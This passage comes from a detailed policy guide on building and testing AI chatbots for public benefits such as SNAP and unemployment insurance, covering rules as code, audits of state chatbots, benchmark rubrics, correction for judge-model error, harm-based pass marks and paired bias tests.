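An adjudicator in Texas who asks about the same household needs a different reply. It can say directly that $10,000 exceeds the state's $5,000 limit, because the adjudicator will make the decision. It should then quote the manual section, give its date, and mention the exceptions. For instance, a household in which everyone receives SSI (a federal payment to poor people who are disabled or over 65) is treated as meeting the asset limit. The reply can use technical terms if they match the manual.

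A staff tool can refuse to answer more readily than one for claimants, because refusing does less harm when the adjudicator can usually ask a supervisor or a policy specialist. If the manual is ambiguous, a staff tool should show both readings, which would mostly confuse a claimant. It should not recommend approving or denying the claim. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that answers legal questions about a particular application is high-risk even if it makes no recommendation.

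If an agency wrote one clause for both claimants and staff and changed only the tone, it would either give claimants a verdict or deprive staff of the detail they need to check one.

### Discretion

Some rules leave the decision to an official's judgement. A person who misses a SNAP work requirement may be excused if they had "good cause". If a claimant missed two weeks of training because their car broke down, whether they had good cause may depend on the bus service, the cost of the repair and whether they told anyone. Code for America advises states to make it easier to report good cause, and to use interviews to find people who are exempt.

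A specification can say how the system should recognise such a case and where to send it, but it should not decide the outcome. If an author writes that illness counts and car trouble doesn't, the system will apply that distinction to everyone, and the agency will have made a new rule without the authority or public scrutiny that a rule requires.

For claimants, the clause should require the system to explain that the rule allows for good reasons, invite the person to describe what happened in their own words, and pass the question to a named team with a deadline. The system must not predict the result, because "That probably won't count" is as discouraging as a refusal, even though no official has made a decision. For staff, the system can fetch the manual's guidance and list the facts still missing, but it should leave them to judge whether the reason is good enough.

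The objection is that human discretion is often inconsistent. One participant in Jo and colleagues' study complained that one caseworker might treat money from a relative as a loan and another might treat it as income, and wanted a standard answer. That complaint is fair, but whether a loan counts as income is a question of law, which the agency can answer once in its manual and the specification can cite. Good cause, by contrast, exists because nobody can list every good reason in advance. Another participant wanted a human at the interview because of "individual circumstances", and remembered a caseworker who had suggested another way to prove housing costs without a lease.

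Authors should therefore sort vague terms into those the manual can define and those an official has to judge each time. If they can't agree on where a term belongs, they should leave it to the official's judgement until the policy head decides.

### Who signs

The policy head signs off the rule and its dates. A lawyer who does not answer to the project signs off that the rule is lawful and that the reply does not cross from information into advice. The manager whose team takes the handovers signs those off, because a promise to call back can't be kept without staff to make the calls. A qualified translator signs off the wording in each language. The supplier can comment but should not sign off any clause, because it isn't responsible for the claimants' benefits.

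Each signature should be dated and expire at the next check. A senior official should then approve the whole specification and take responsibility for switching the system off. If nobody will sign a clause, the system should decline questions on that topic and pass them to a person.

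## Keeping eligibility rules and sums in checkable code

A system can quote a rule correctly and still get the sum wrong. Ho and colleagues audited state unemployment chatbots and found two that did this. Florida requires a claimant's wages over a 12-month "base period" to be at least one and a half times their wages in their highest-paid quarter. A claimant who earned $3,000 in that quarter needs $4,500 over the base period, but Florida's chatbot concluded that $7,000 was not enough. Michigan's chatbot listed the right quarters for working out a base period but then picked the wrong four.

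Better retrieval would not have prevented either mistake, because both chatbots already had the rule. In a safer design, the language model collects the facts and explains the result, while an ordinary program applies the thresholds, dates and formulas. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a program has an advantage however good the models get, because a lawyer can compare it with the statute line by line and it returns the same result for the same facts until someone changes it.

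Governments call this practice "rules as code", and it predates current chatbots. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it began with a New Zealand programme in 2018. Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and French finance officials have coded parts of their tax law in a language called Catala.

### Working out a base period

The auditors asked Michigan's chatbot about a claim for unemployment between January 5 and April 4, 2020. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) defines the base period as the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the person's benefit year begins. If the benefit year begins in the first quarter of 2020, the five quarters are these:

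| Quarter | Standard base period | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2018 | Yes | No |
| January–March 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| April–June 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| July–September 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| October–December 2019 | No | Yes |

The base period therefore runs from October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2019. The chatbot dropped the oldest quarter instead of the newest. Michigan UIA (2012), the state's unemployment agency, explains that it leaves out the newest quarter because employers are still sending in wage reports for it.

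The chatbot's four quarters are the alternate base period, which Michigan UIA uses only if wages in the standard period are too low. If wages in the alternate period are also too low, the agency has a further test, the "alternate earnings qualifier". A seasonal worker who earned most of their money in late 2018 might qualify under the standard period, but if they followed the chatbot's answer, they would leave out their best quarter and could decide not to claim.

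A programmer can number the quarters in sequence and always take those from five to two places before the current one. This program can still go wrong near the start or end of a quarter. The dates in the question cover exactly 13 weeks, from a Sunday to a Saturday, probably because benefit years begin at the start of a week. If so, a claim filed on Thursday, April 2 still belongs to the first quarter. A program that used only the filing date would put the claim in the second quarter and return the calendar year 2019, the same wrong answer the chatbot gave.

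### From a person's words to a result

The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) set three wage conditions for eligibility: the applicant must have wages in at least two quarters of the base period, and their total must be at least 1.5 times the wages in their best quarter and at least $3,400. Suppose someone who applies in April 2026 writes that they made "three grand last spring, 2,500 over the summer and 1,500 in the fall".

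1. Extract the facts. The model puts each amount into a field for its quarter of 2025. The person did not mention January to March, so that field stays blank and the system asks about it. The model must not fill it with a guess, even a likely one.

2. Confirm them. The system shows the person all four amounts and asks whether they are right, whether they are before tax, and whether anything is missing. A case that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, took from California's hearing records shows why the last question matters. A person living alone in San Diego County had wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30. The total of $2,678.41 was over the SNAP limit of $2,082, and the county ended the benefit. A system that asked only "What do you earn?" would have recorded $728.11 and put this person far below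 the limit.

3. Run the rules. The Florida claimant has wages in three quarters, and their $7,000 total exceeds both $4,500 and $3,400, so they pass all three conditions.

4. Return the result with the rule that produced it. The program passes on the outcome, the amounts and the subsection of the statute. The model puts these into plain words, but the software should insert the amounts itself and hold back any reply whose figures differ from the program's.

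PolicyEngine, an open program that calculates US taxes and benefits, already has an AI feature that explains its results in plain language, according to Digital Government Hub.

Even when code does the sum, there are limits on who may give the result to a claimant. Ho and colleagues note that the US Department of Labor reserves such personal advice for merit staff. A public chatbot could show the calculation as an illustration and invite the person to file regardless of the result, since the state will use the employers' figures.

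### Can a language model write the code?

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Digital Benefits Network, describes four experiments testing whether language models could help turn hundreds of pages of policy into a program. The experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

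| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer eligibility questions without the state manual | 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness |
| Summarise the rules from the state manual | For SNAP, 4.2 to 4.8 for accuracy, 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness |
| Fill in a template of rules, such as income limits | From memory, every income and asset limit wrong. With the manual, nearly all values right |
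| Write a program for one SNAP rule in Georgia | Three approaches, none fully correct |

The manual made answers more accurate, but they were still incomplete. In its worst answer on Georgia, GPT-4o listed being aged 53 to 59 and joining a work program among the criteria for SNAP. It had taken conditions from narrower rules and presented them as general requirements, so a 30-year-old would conclude that they could not apply.

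Templates worked much better because they specified what the model had to look for. The main weakness was missing source text. The document collection lacked the passage on how long SNAP awards last in Georgia, and the model filled in a wrong value. A template should therefore allow "not found" as an answer and require a citation for every value.

The fourth experiment covered who must register for work in Georgia. With brief instructions, GPT-4o wrote a program that crashed because it used a person's school status without asking for it. With detailed instructions, the program ran and was partly correct, but the thresholds were scattered through the logic, so staff would have to edit the program whenever a limit changed.

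A step-by-step approach did worse, although the researchers had expected it to do better. The model first summarised the policy, then outlined the program, then wrote it. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but omitted the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The outline exempted every carer, although the rule exempts only people caring for a young child or someone who is incapacitated. The final program did not run.

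These results are old, and current models write far better code. Two people who were not experts in state policy scored the first two experiments, and the fourth covered a single rule. Crashes matter least because staff would notice them at once. A program that runs but wrongly exempts every carer is more dangerous, and a better model could still write one if the exception is on another page of the manual.

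Some evidence already suggests that stronger models can do more of this work. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did best on tax cases when, without worked examples, it translated the facts and some of the legal rules into a program. Smaller models solved only a handful of cases this way.

The Georgetown team had no test cases written by policy experts, which limited what it could conclude. Before anyone runs the program, an agency should ask an expert who has not seen the code to work out the answers to test cases by hand, including cases just above and just below each threshold.

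### Letting a program choose the questions

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) uses code to decide which questions to ask. Its benchmark, BeNYfits, covers 82 programs available to New Yorkers, such as tax credits, child care and housing help. A language model plays a member of an invented household and answers questions. The system under test must find out which programs the household qualifies for in as few questions as it can.

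The ProADA system first has GPT-4o write a short program for each benefit. The software runs the program with no facts, and the program stops at the first fact it needs, such as whether the person is homeless. The language model writes a question asking for that fact, converts the reply into a value and stores it. The software then runs the program again, repeating these steps until it gets a result, so the system never asks questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

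The researchers scored each system with F1, which combines the precision and recall of its "eligible" answers into one number from 0 to 100.

| System | F1 | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 38.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before each step | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning before each step | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| ProADA with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

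GPT-4o without the program did about as well as guessing, often because it stopped asking questions too early. ProADA was clearly better with a similar number of questions, but still not good. On households that resembled the city's population, it was right 86.8 percent of the time. Only 15.5 percent of the correct answers were "eligible", so a system that rejected everyone would have scored 84.5 percent. ProADA found two-thirds of the eligible cases in this set and 39 percent in a harder set built to cover unusual routes through the rules. One of the researchers did the same job by hand and got 35 of 39 cases right.

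An agency could not let this version tell people that they don't qualify, but some of its mistakes are fixable. The program could not continue when someone replied "I don't know", as real claimants often do. One fix would be to run the rules with each possible answer and move on if the result is the same. ProADA also lost track of which family member it was asking about, and did better when users gave names.

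Two features are worth copying. The researchers generated 10,000 random households and kept just 56 that together covered every route through the rules, which gives an agency an easy way to build a thorough test set. Because the large commercial model only writes the programs, a smaller model on the agency's own computers can handle the conversation, so details such as income or domestic violence need not reach an outside company. ProADA with a small Llama model scored 46.2, higher than any system without a program.

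### Results from 2026

The models in BeNYfits are now old, but newer ones also get many of these sums wrong without outside tools. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) records PolicyEngine's tests, which asked models for 14 figures, including SNAP and income tax, on each of 100 households. In February, four models came within 10 percent of the right answer on 62 to 72 percent of the figures. That margin is generous, since it would allow an error of almost $19 a month on an average SNAP benefit. When three of the models could call PolicyEngine, all 4,200 of their answers were exactly right.

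The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. PolicyEngine also produced the reference answers, the test read each result straight from the program's output, and the test software supplied the household's details if a model left them out. The score is therefore little evidence that models can collect facts, and no evidence that PolicyEngine has the law right. PolicyEngine's notes to *PolicyBench* describe its reference figures as "not administrative truth". An earlier version of the test tried to extract answers from the models' wordy replies and picked up income figures instead. A hurried claimant could easily make the same mistake, so the reply should put the result first.

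Columbia University's DAPLab tests whether a model can collect missing facts, which PolicyBench does not test. Its tax benchmark gives the model some of a taxpayer's facts, official guidance and an empty return. The model has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question. The lab tested nine models and found that they still had difficulty with filing.

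Code can also check the reasons officials give. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla had o1 translate California's SNAP manual into logical rules, each with its citation. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, then compared those rules with the explanation in a notice. The researchers made a faulty copy of each of 50 real cases by reversing the outcome. For example, a notice citing excess income now approved the claim. The solver classified about 98 percent of the 100 versions correctly. It was much less reliable at identifying the relevant rule, with F1 scores from 51 for income to 83 for citizenship.

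Reversing the outcome is a crude error that a careful clerk would notice. Real notices more often cite the right rule with a wrong figure or ignore an exemption, and the study did not test for these errors. The method is promising as a check before notices go out, but a notice based on someone else's payslip can still pass.

### Where the code can go wrong

A mistake in the code affects everyone it applies to, as Robodebt's averaging did. This consistency makes the mistake easier to find and fix than a chatbot's occasional errors, provided the agency has recorded the facts, the result and the program version for each case. With those records, the agency can correct the rule, rerun old cases and contact the people whose results change, instead of waiting for complaints.

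Correct code can still give the wrong result if the facts entered are wrong, and small errors matter most near a threshold. In Florida, a claimant's total wages must be at least 1.5 times their wages in their best quarter. A claimant who reports $4,600 in total and $3,000 in their best quarter passes by $100. If they forgot a $300 bonus in that quarter, their total rises to $4,900 but the threshold rises to $4,950, and they fail. The software can rerun the rules with slightly higher and lower amounts, and ask for payslips only when the result changes.

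Some terms cannot be turned into code. Florida's law contains the formula for wages, but it also requires claimants to attest that they have not refused "suitable work". Like "good cause" in SNAP, that phrase calls for an official's judgement. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which used language models to turn policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

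Programmers tend to get around such terms by adding a yes-or-no field called something like "refused suitable work". The code then looks complete, but whoever fills in the field makes the legal judgement, and that may be a language model reading a claimant's message. The program should instead stop at the term and send the case to an official, as it should for "good cause".

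## Testing answers before release

Even when software does the calculations, a language model writes the reply, so an agency needs evidence that the replies are right before claimants rely on them. To get this evidence, staff need to sample real questions, have experts list what a good answer contains, simulate the conversation, grade the replies, check the grader, and set a pass mark based on how much harm a mistake would do. Many US states have launched chatbots without publishing such evidence.

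### An audit of 26 state chatbots

Ho and colleagues searched state websites for chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance and found them in 26 states. In July 2025 they asked each one three questions of increasing difficulty and counted a reply as helpful if it answered the question or linked to a page that did. Five of the chatbots appeared to use a language model to write replies. Most of the others matched the user's words to stored answers.

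| Question | Helpful, all 26 | Helpful, 5 generative | Helpful, other 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| What documents do I need to file? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Some of the unhelpful replies could do harm. New Jersey's chatbot answered a question about documents by saying that the federal pandemic benefits had ended, which might convince a newly unemployed person that there was nothing to claim. Colorado's chatbot answered a question about quitting for health reasons with a warning that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions. Texas's chatbot passed the auditors straight to a live agent, which did not count as helpful, though many claimants would prefer it.

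The auditors then asked the five generative chatbots eleven harder questions about minimum earnings, base periods, labor disputes, holidays, job searches and overpayments.

| State | Right | Wrong, partly wrong or unverifiable | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mississippi | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Michigan | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

All nine bad answers concerned a number or a date, including the two calculation errors described in the section on checkable code. Mississippi's chatbot gave the maximum weekly benefit as $275 when it was $235, perhaps because it had drawn on a bill that died in committee. The chatbots answered questions about legal conditions much better. One question included the false claim that people who leave a job because they dislike it still qualify for benefits. Florida's chatbot replied, "Thank you. What else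 can I help you with today?", but four others corrected the claim.

Eleven questions are too few to rank the states. A chatbot that gets ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 59 percent to over 99 percent. The count also gives every mistake the same weight. Indiana's chatbot told people to do three job-search activities a week when the state requires two, which means some extra effort for a claimant. Florida's calculation error could cost a claimant the whole benefit. A test like this takes an outsider a day or two and is a good way to find serious faults, but an agency needs much more evidence before it releases a system.

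### Choosing the questions

The best test questions come from claimants, through call recordings, chat logs, letters and appeals. Staff should remove personal details, sort the questions by topic and draw a random sample, keeping misspellings and unclear wording. They should then add rare questions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as one from someone who has just received a termination notice. They should score the two sets separately, because only the random sample estimates how the system will do on an ordinary day.

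Before writing any tests, someone who knows the benefit well should spend time using the system to see how it fails. Propel started its SNAP tests this way, then tested simple facts, such as the maximum benefit for one person. A model that gets the income limit wrong is likely to fail on harder tasks, such as judging whether a refusal on income grounds is worth appealing. Propel's experts type questions and expected answers into a spreadsheet, and the open-source program Promptfoo runs these tests on several models at once, so the experts don't need to write code.

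The simplest automatic check looks for a particular word or number in the reply. It costs little to run, but it would pass a reply that mentions the right figure and then rejects it. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they don't show the model's reasoning. When a model fails one, Propel's testers often ask it again without the restriction and read the longer answer, which shows them what went wrong and often gives them an idea for a new test.

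An agency without logs might consider having a model write the questions. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) did this in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, the Open Data Institute's test of general models mentioned earlier. At little cost, they collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and expected answers for invented people, in a style based on online forum posts.

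A test question written from a guidance page always has its answer on that page, but real claimants also ask about things the website leaves out, such as how their local office rebooks a missed interview. Writing questions from pages also produces more questions on topics with more pages, whether or not people ask about them. Generated questions are useful for checking that a system can answer from the guidance, but they can't show whether the guidance covers what people need.

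Developers should not see all the test questions. If they adjust the system until it passes questions they have seen, its score no longer predicts how well it will answer new ones. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, uses 230 of its 459 SNAP questions, chosen at random, only for published results.

The number of questions matters most when an agency scores individual topics. If a system gets 90 percent of 230 questions right, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. With 100 questions it is about six points, and with six questions the score is almost meaningless. An agency that wants to know how its system handles overpayments therefore needs about 100 questions on that topic.

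### Writing the rubrics

A rubric is a list of points, set by experts, that a good answer must contain or avoid. Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench is the largest published example for welfare benefits. Its 459 questions cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts validated its 2,931 grading criteria, about six per question.

Each criterion in the rubric should be a single point that two people would mark the same way, such as "gives $5,000 as the limit for most Texas households" rather than "explains the asset limit well". Most criteria can be copied from the "must say" and "must not say" fields of the behaviour specification. The prohibitions are as important as the requirements, because under a rubric that lists only good points, a reply can earn full marks even if it contains a sentence that stops someone from applying.

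Experts also have to decide which qualities to grade. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a small SNAP test that grades factual accuracy, policy adherence, completeness, safety and tone. Grading them separately is sensible because a pleasant tone could offset a wrong deadline in an average score.

Majithia and colleagues used a different method, and its weakness shows why a rubric is worth the experts' time. Their software splits each reply into single claims, and a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, checks each claim against the expected answer. The score combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with the number of supported claims relative to the number of expected facts. Because the method doesn't check which facts the claims cover, a reply could state one easy fact in several ways, leave out the exception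 that matters and still get full credit for completeness.

The results suggest that the judge was also lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87 out of 1, although its replies made nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers did. A reply with that many extra claims can score that high only if the judge accepts more claims than the expected answer contains facts. The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, probably accepted claims that were merely consistent with the expected answer. Majithia and colleagues report that a human check of 100 outputs showed strong agreement, but give no agreement rate for this step.

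### Simulating the conversation

Claimants rarely give all the relevant facts in their first message. In one of Vals AI's examples, someone asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and a good adviser needs to know how much the bonus was and whether it will recur. A test that grades only the first reply can't show whether a system asks for missing facts.

Public Benefits Bench therefore uses three models. The model under test answers the question and may ask for more information. Another model, GPT-5.5, plays the claimant and replies from a set of notes on the person's circumstances. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, grades the conversation against the rubric. Vals AI ran twelve models with and without conversation, and with and without web search. These are the average shares of criteria they met in the current version, v1.1:

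| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone raised the average by 24.5 points, and web search alone by 4.5. Vals AI compares this to SNAP offices, where a well-conducted interview is known to be the best way to improve accuracy.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In Vals AI's June results for an earlier version with the same number of questions, the four averages were 42.9, 49.5, 50.0 and 56.3 percent, with conversation and search each adding about seven points. An agency can reasonably conclude that its system should ask questions, but it should not expect its scores to double.

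The simulated claimant's notes may also inflate the gain. In the one conversation that Vals AI publishes in full, a person in Missouri asks how long SNAP money stays on their card after they lose eligibility. The notes resemble a marking scheme that requires an exact expiry period, the notice the state must give and a warning about theft. The simulated claimant asks pointed follow-up questions about the expiry rule and the notice. Real claimants don't know what a complete answer contains, so they can't steer the system towards it. The notes should contain only facts the person would know, and only the grader should see the rubric.

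Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to simulate users because it followed its instructions 99.89 percent of the time, but that does not show it behaves like a claimant. An agency should also write notes for simulating people who answer only half of a question, mix up weekly and monthly pay, switch to Spanish or stop replying after two messages. Caseworkers will recognise these people and can say whether the simulation is believable.

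### What Public Benefits Bench found

On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark with 76.93 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 and a model called Wonder Full with 73.75. Claude Opus 5 was still first on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page in late November. The October ranking does not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models don't always do better, as GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6 percent and the older GPT-5.5 scored 60.9 percent.

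These models used open web search, whereas an agency would normally give its system the state's own manual, so the scores poorly predict how that system would perform. The models also took too long for a live chat. Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time per question and cost $3.95. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3 percent in under three and a half minutes.

The score is the share of criteria met, although Vals AI's June summary described it as the share of questions answered correctly. If a model meets 77 percent of criteria, with about 6.4 criteria per question, and the misses fall at random, only about 19 percent of its answers will meet every criterion. If the misses cluster in a few very bad answers, as many as 77 percent could. An agency should publish both the share of criteria met and the share of answers that meet every criterion, because each claimant relies on a single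 answer.

The criteria also count equally. In the Missouri example, a warning not to build up a large balance because it could be stolen counts as much as the date the money expires. Vals AI plans to classify questions by what is at stake.

The averages for the twelve models, with both conversation and search, vary widely by topic:

| Topic | Criteria met | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 41.2% | 3 |
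| Fraud | 41.5% | 6 |
| Citizenship and immigration status | 51.7% | 6 |
| Termination | 52.7% | 5 |
| Income | 54.8% | 43 |
| Household composition | 55.1% | 22 |
| Certification periods (the best topic) | 86.1% | 2 |

The lowest and highest figures are based on only a handful of questions and could easily change with a different set. The results for income and household composition are more reliable, and probably more worrying because nearly every SNAP claim depends on both. Vals AI's experts found that models did worst on questions that depended on a local office's procedures, involved recent changes in the law, or required applying several rules at once. An agency could fix part of this without a better model by publishing its own procedures.

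### Checking the grader

Experts can't read every reply each time developers change something, so most large tests rely on a model judge, as GDS does for GOV.UK Chat. The judge makes mistakes too. Vals AI had experts grade 20 replies and compared their verdicts with those of four candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts most often, on 80.6 percent of 124 criteria. The published counts add up to only 122:

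| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts passed it | 67 | 15 |
| Experts failed it | 7 | 33 |

The judge passed 67 of the 82 criteria that the experts passed, a rate called its sensitivity (81.7 percent). It failed 33 of the 40 that the experts failed, which is its specificity (82.5 percent). These two rates make it possible to estimate what the experts would have said about the whole test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from the 1970s that researchers first used to correct medical screening tests:

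true score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Claude Opus 5 this gives (0.769 + 0.825 − 1) ÷ (0.817 + 0.825 − 1) = 0.594 ÷ 0.642, or about 93 percent. To check this, suppose 93 of every 100 criteria are really met. The judge passes about 76 of those and wrongly passes one of the other seven, for 77 in all.

The margin is wide because the experts graded few criteria. The confidence interval Lee and colleagues propose runs from about 81 to 100 percent. Even this interval is too narrow, because the criteria came from only 20 replies and a judge that misreads one reply may grade several of its criteria wrongly. Halving the margin would take about four times as many expert grades, or roughly 500.

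With these error rates, the judge understates scores above about 49 percent and overstates scores below it. Correcting for this would lower the average for a single reply without search from 28.2 to about 17 percent and widen every gap between models or conditions by more than half.

The 93 percent depends on several assumptions:

- The experts' verdicts are right. If two experts would disagree on one criterion in five, the judge's 80 percent agreement is as good as a person's, and the criteria need rewriting.
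- The 122 criteria are typical of the whole test.
- The judge makes mistakes on Claude Opus 5's replies as often as on the replies the experts graded, which came from GPT-5.5.

The last assumption is the weakest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on exam questions answered by two models. Each judge was about equally reliable for both models in mathematics, but much less reliable for one model than for the other in biology. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates led one comparison to rank the worse model higher with high confidence.

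Vals AI's judge may also score models unevenly because it is a Claude model. Claude models hold four of the top five places. Researchers disagree about how much judges favour models from their own family, and a check on GPT-5.5's replies couldn't reveal whether this judge does.

Another kind of correction, in its simplest form, adds the judge's average error to the score. The experts passed 82 of the 122 criteria and the judge passed 74, so the judge was too strict by 6.6 points. Adding this to Claude Opus 5's 76.9 percent gives 83.5 percent. This method assumes that the judge is equally strict overall whatever the quality of the replies, while the other formula assumes that it makes each kind of mistake at a constant rate. Fiedler found that a refined version of the additive method held up better in simulations, provided that experts grade replies from the model under test. Vals AI's sample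 does not meet that condition, so neither 93 nor 83.5 percent is reliable. Claude Opus 5 probably meets more of the criteria than its published score suggests, unless the judge favours it.

An agency can avoid most of this uncertainty by having two experts separately grade about 500 criteria from its own system's replies and settle their disagreements, then measuring the judge's error rates against their grades. It should repeat this if it changes the model, since the judge may make different mistakes on the new model's replies.

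No formula can identify the individual mistakes that the judge missed. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, passed 7 of the 40 criteria that the experts marked as failed. If a failure could lead to someone losing their benefit, an expert should read the reply whatever the judge decided.

### When "I don't know" is the best answer

States can remove unused SNAP money from a card either after 274 days without any activity on the account or 274 days after each deposit, even if the person uses the card regularly. According to the rubric, Missouri counts from each deposit.

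In the published conversation, the model under test explained both methods and reported that it had found no public source showing which one Missouri uses, because the state's policy memos were behind a password. It wrote that it was "not going to guess" and advised the claimant to assume the stricter rule. It correctly worked out when each of two deposits would expire and suggested spending the money before the earlier date, so a claimant who followed the advice would lose nothing.

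The model met three of the five criteria. Vals AI does not say which two it missed, but one was almost certainly the criterion that required it to state Missouri's method. The model had no chance of meeting that criterion after admitting that it didn't know, whereas guessing one of the two methods would have given it an even chance. But if it had guessed wrong, the claimant might have kept using the card, believing that this protected the older deposits, and lost them.

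The criterion is not unreasonable, since claimants in Missouri deserve to know the rule and a system with access to the state's manual should be able to state it. But the rubric scores an answer that admits it can't confirm the rule the same as one that gets the rule wrong. A fairer scheme gives one point for the right rule, none for a clear "I can't confirm this" with safe advice, and a penalty for the wrong rule. With a penalty of four points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 80 percent sure, because at 80 percent the expected gain of 0.8 equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 4. The penalty should depend on the harm, perhaps one point for a wrong office opening time and ten or more for a wrong appeal deadline.

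Abstentions need to be counted as well as errors, because a system that refuses every question makes no mistakes. Majithia and colleagues reported them separately from accuracy and found that none of their eleven models abstained on more than 1.6 percent of questions. That is very low for models answering from memory about rules that change every year. However, the study's count of abstentions includes replies that point out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it, which are sometimes the most useful replies a claimant can get.

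The reply in the Missouri conversation was also too long, which the rubric did not measure. The person asked a one-sentence question and got several hundred words, with a table, a list of sources and a warning about a different benefit. An agency should add a criterion for length, or ask a few claimants to read the reply and say what they would do next.

### Setting the pass mark

A single pass mark can hide serious mistakes, as a single accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat can, so it is better to set one for each kind of failure, according to the harm it does. An agency could start from these and adjust them:

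| Failure | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Could cost someone a benefit or leave them without food | Tells an eligible person that they don't qualify | None in 300 questions, with an expert reading every reply |
| Could cause a debt or a missed deadline | Gives the wrong date for reporting a new job | Fewer than phone staff make on the same questions |
| Leaves out something useful | Doesn't mention that a late form may restore payments | At least 90 percent of these criteria met, after correcting for the judge |
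| Is hard to follow | Uses words that claimants don't know | Testers with low literacy can say what to do next |

The figure is 300 because a system that made the most serious kind of mistake on 1 percent of such questions would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 without one (0.99 to the power of 300). A clean run is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent.

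Whether a 1 percent rate of serious mistakes is low enough depends on how many people use the system. If 10,000 people a month ask whether to apply, it could wrongly discourage up to 100 of them. If each applied three months late, at the 2024 average of $187 a month they would together lose about $56,000 for every month the system ran. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the agency would need about 3,000 test questions answered without a serious mistake. An agency that can't afford to have experts read that many answers could have the system give a fixed, approved reply to people who ask whether to apply.

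The second pass mark requires a test of the phone line. Test callers should ask staff the same questions, and the same experts should grade the answers without knowing whether they came from a person or a machine. The test calls described earlier showed that matching staff is not always a high standard. Staff accuracy can improve, though sometimes the line becomes harder to reach. The IRS cut its help line's error rate from 38 percent in 1987 to 9 percent in 2008, but callers waited longer and fewer got through.

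Matching the staff's error rate may still not be enough. Ho and colleagues point out that a chatbot may attract people who would never have called, so the same error rate can mislead more people in total. Those people might otherwise have had no advice, so the agency has to weigh the benefit of reaching them against the harm of misleading more people. Users may also trust an instant, personal answer more than a hurried one on the phone, though the evidence for this is thin. An agency can test this in a small pilot by asking people whether they checked the answer before acting on it.

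The agency should apply the pass marks to each topic separately, and it need not release every topic at once. If the system passes on lost cards but fails on denials, it can answer questions about lost cards and send anyone with a denial letter straight to a member of staff.

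## Testing for unequal treatment

A system can meet every pass mark and still treat some claimants worse than others. Suppose two people with the same savings ask the same question about food stamps, one signing as Emily and the other as Fatima. Even if both replies give the right rule, Fatima's may be colder or ask for immigration papers that nobody needs at that point. Or the system may send her to the office while answering Emily. A summary of one person's case file may also be shorter and omit a symptom. An agency should measure these differences separately, because a system that refuses more of one group's questions may show fewer wrong answers for that group.

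Agencies have two main ways to test for unequal treatment. They can grade real cases and compare error rates between groups, such as women and men or younger and older people. This shows what happens to real claimants but not why, because groups bring different cases. Older people, for example, are more likely to have a pension, which complicates the calculation. Agencies can also run paired tests, which change one personal attribute, keep the facts of the case the same and compare the outputs, so any consistent difference comes from the attribute.

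### A paired test on 1,000 cases

Suppose an agency writes two versions of each of 1,000 questions. The versions differ only in the name and pronouns, which suggest group A in one and group B in the other. Experts then grade all 2,000 replies with the names hidden.

| | Reply to B acceptable | Reply to B faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply to A acceptable** | 906 | 14 |
| **Reply to A faulty** | 30 | 50 |

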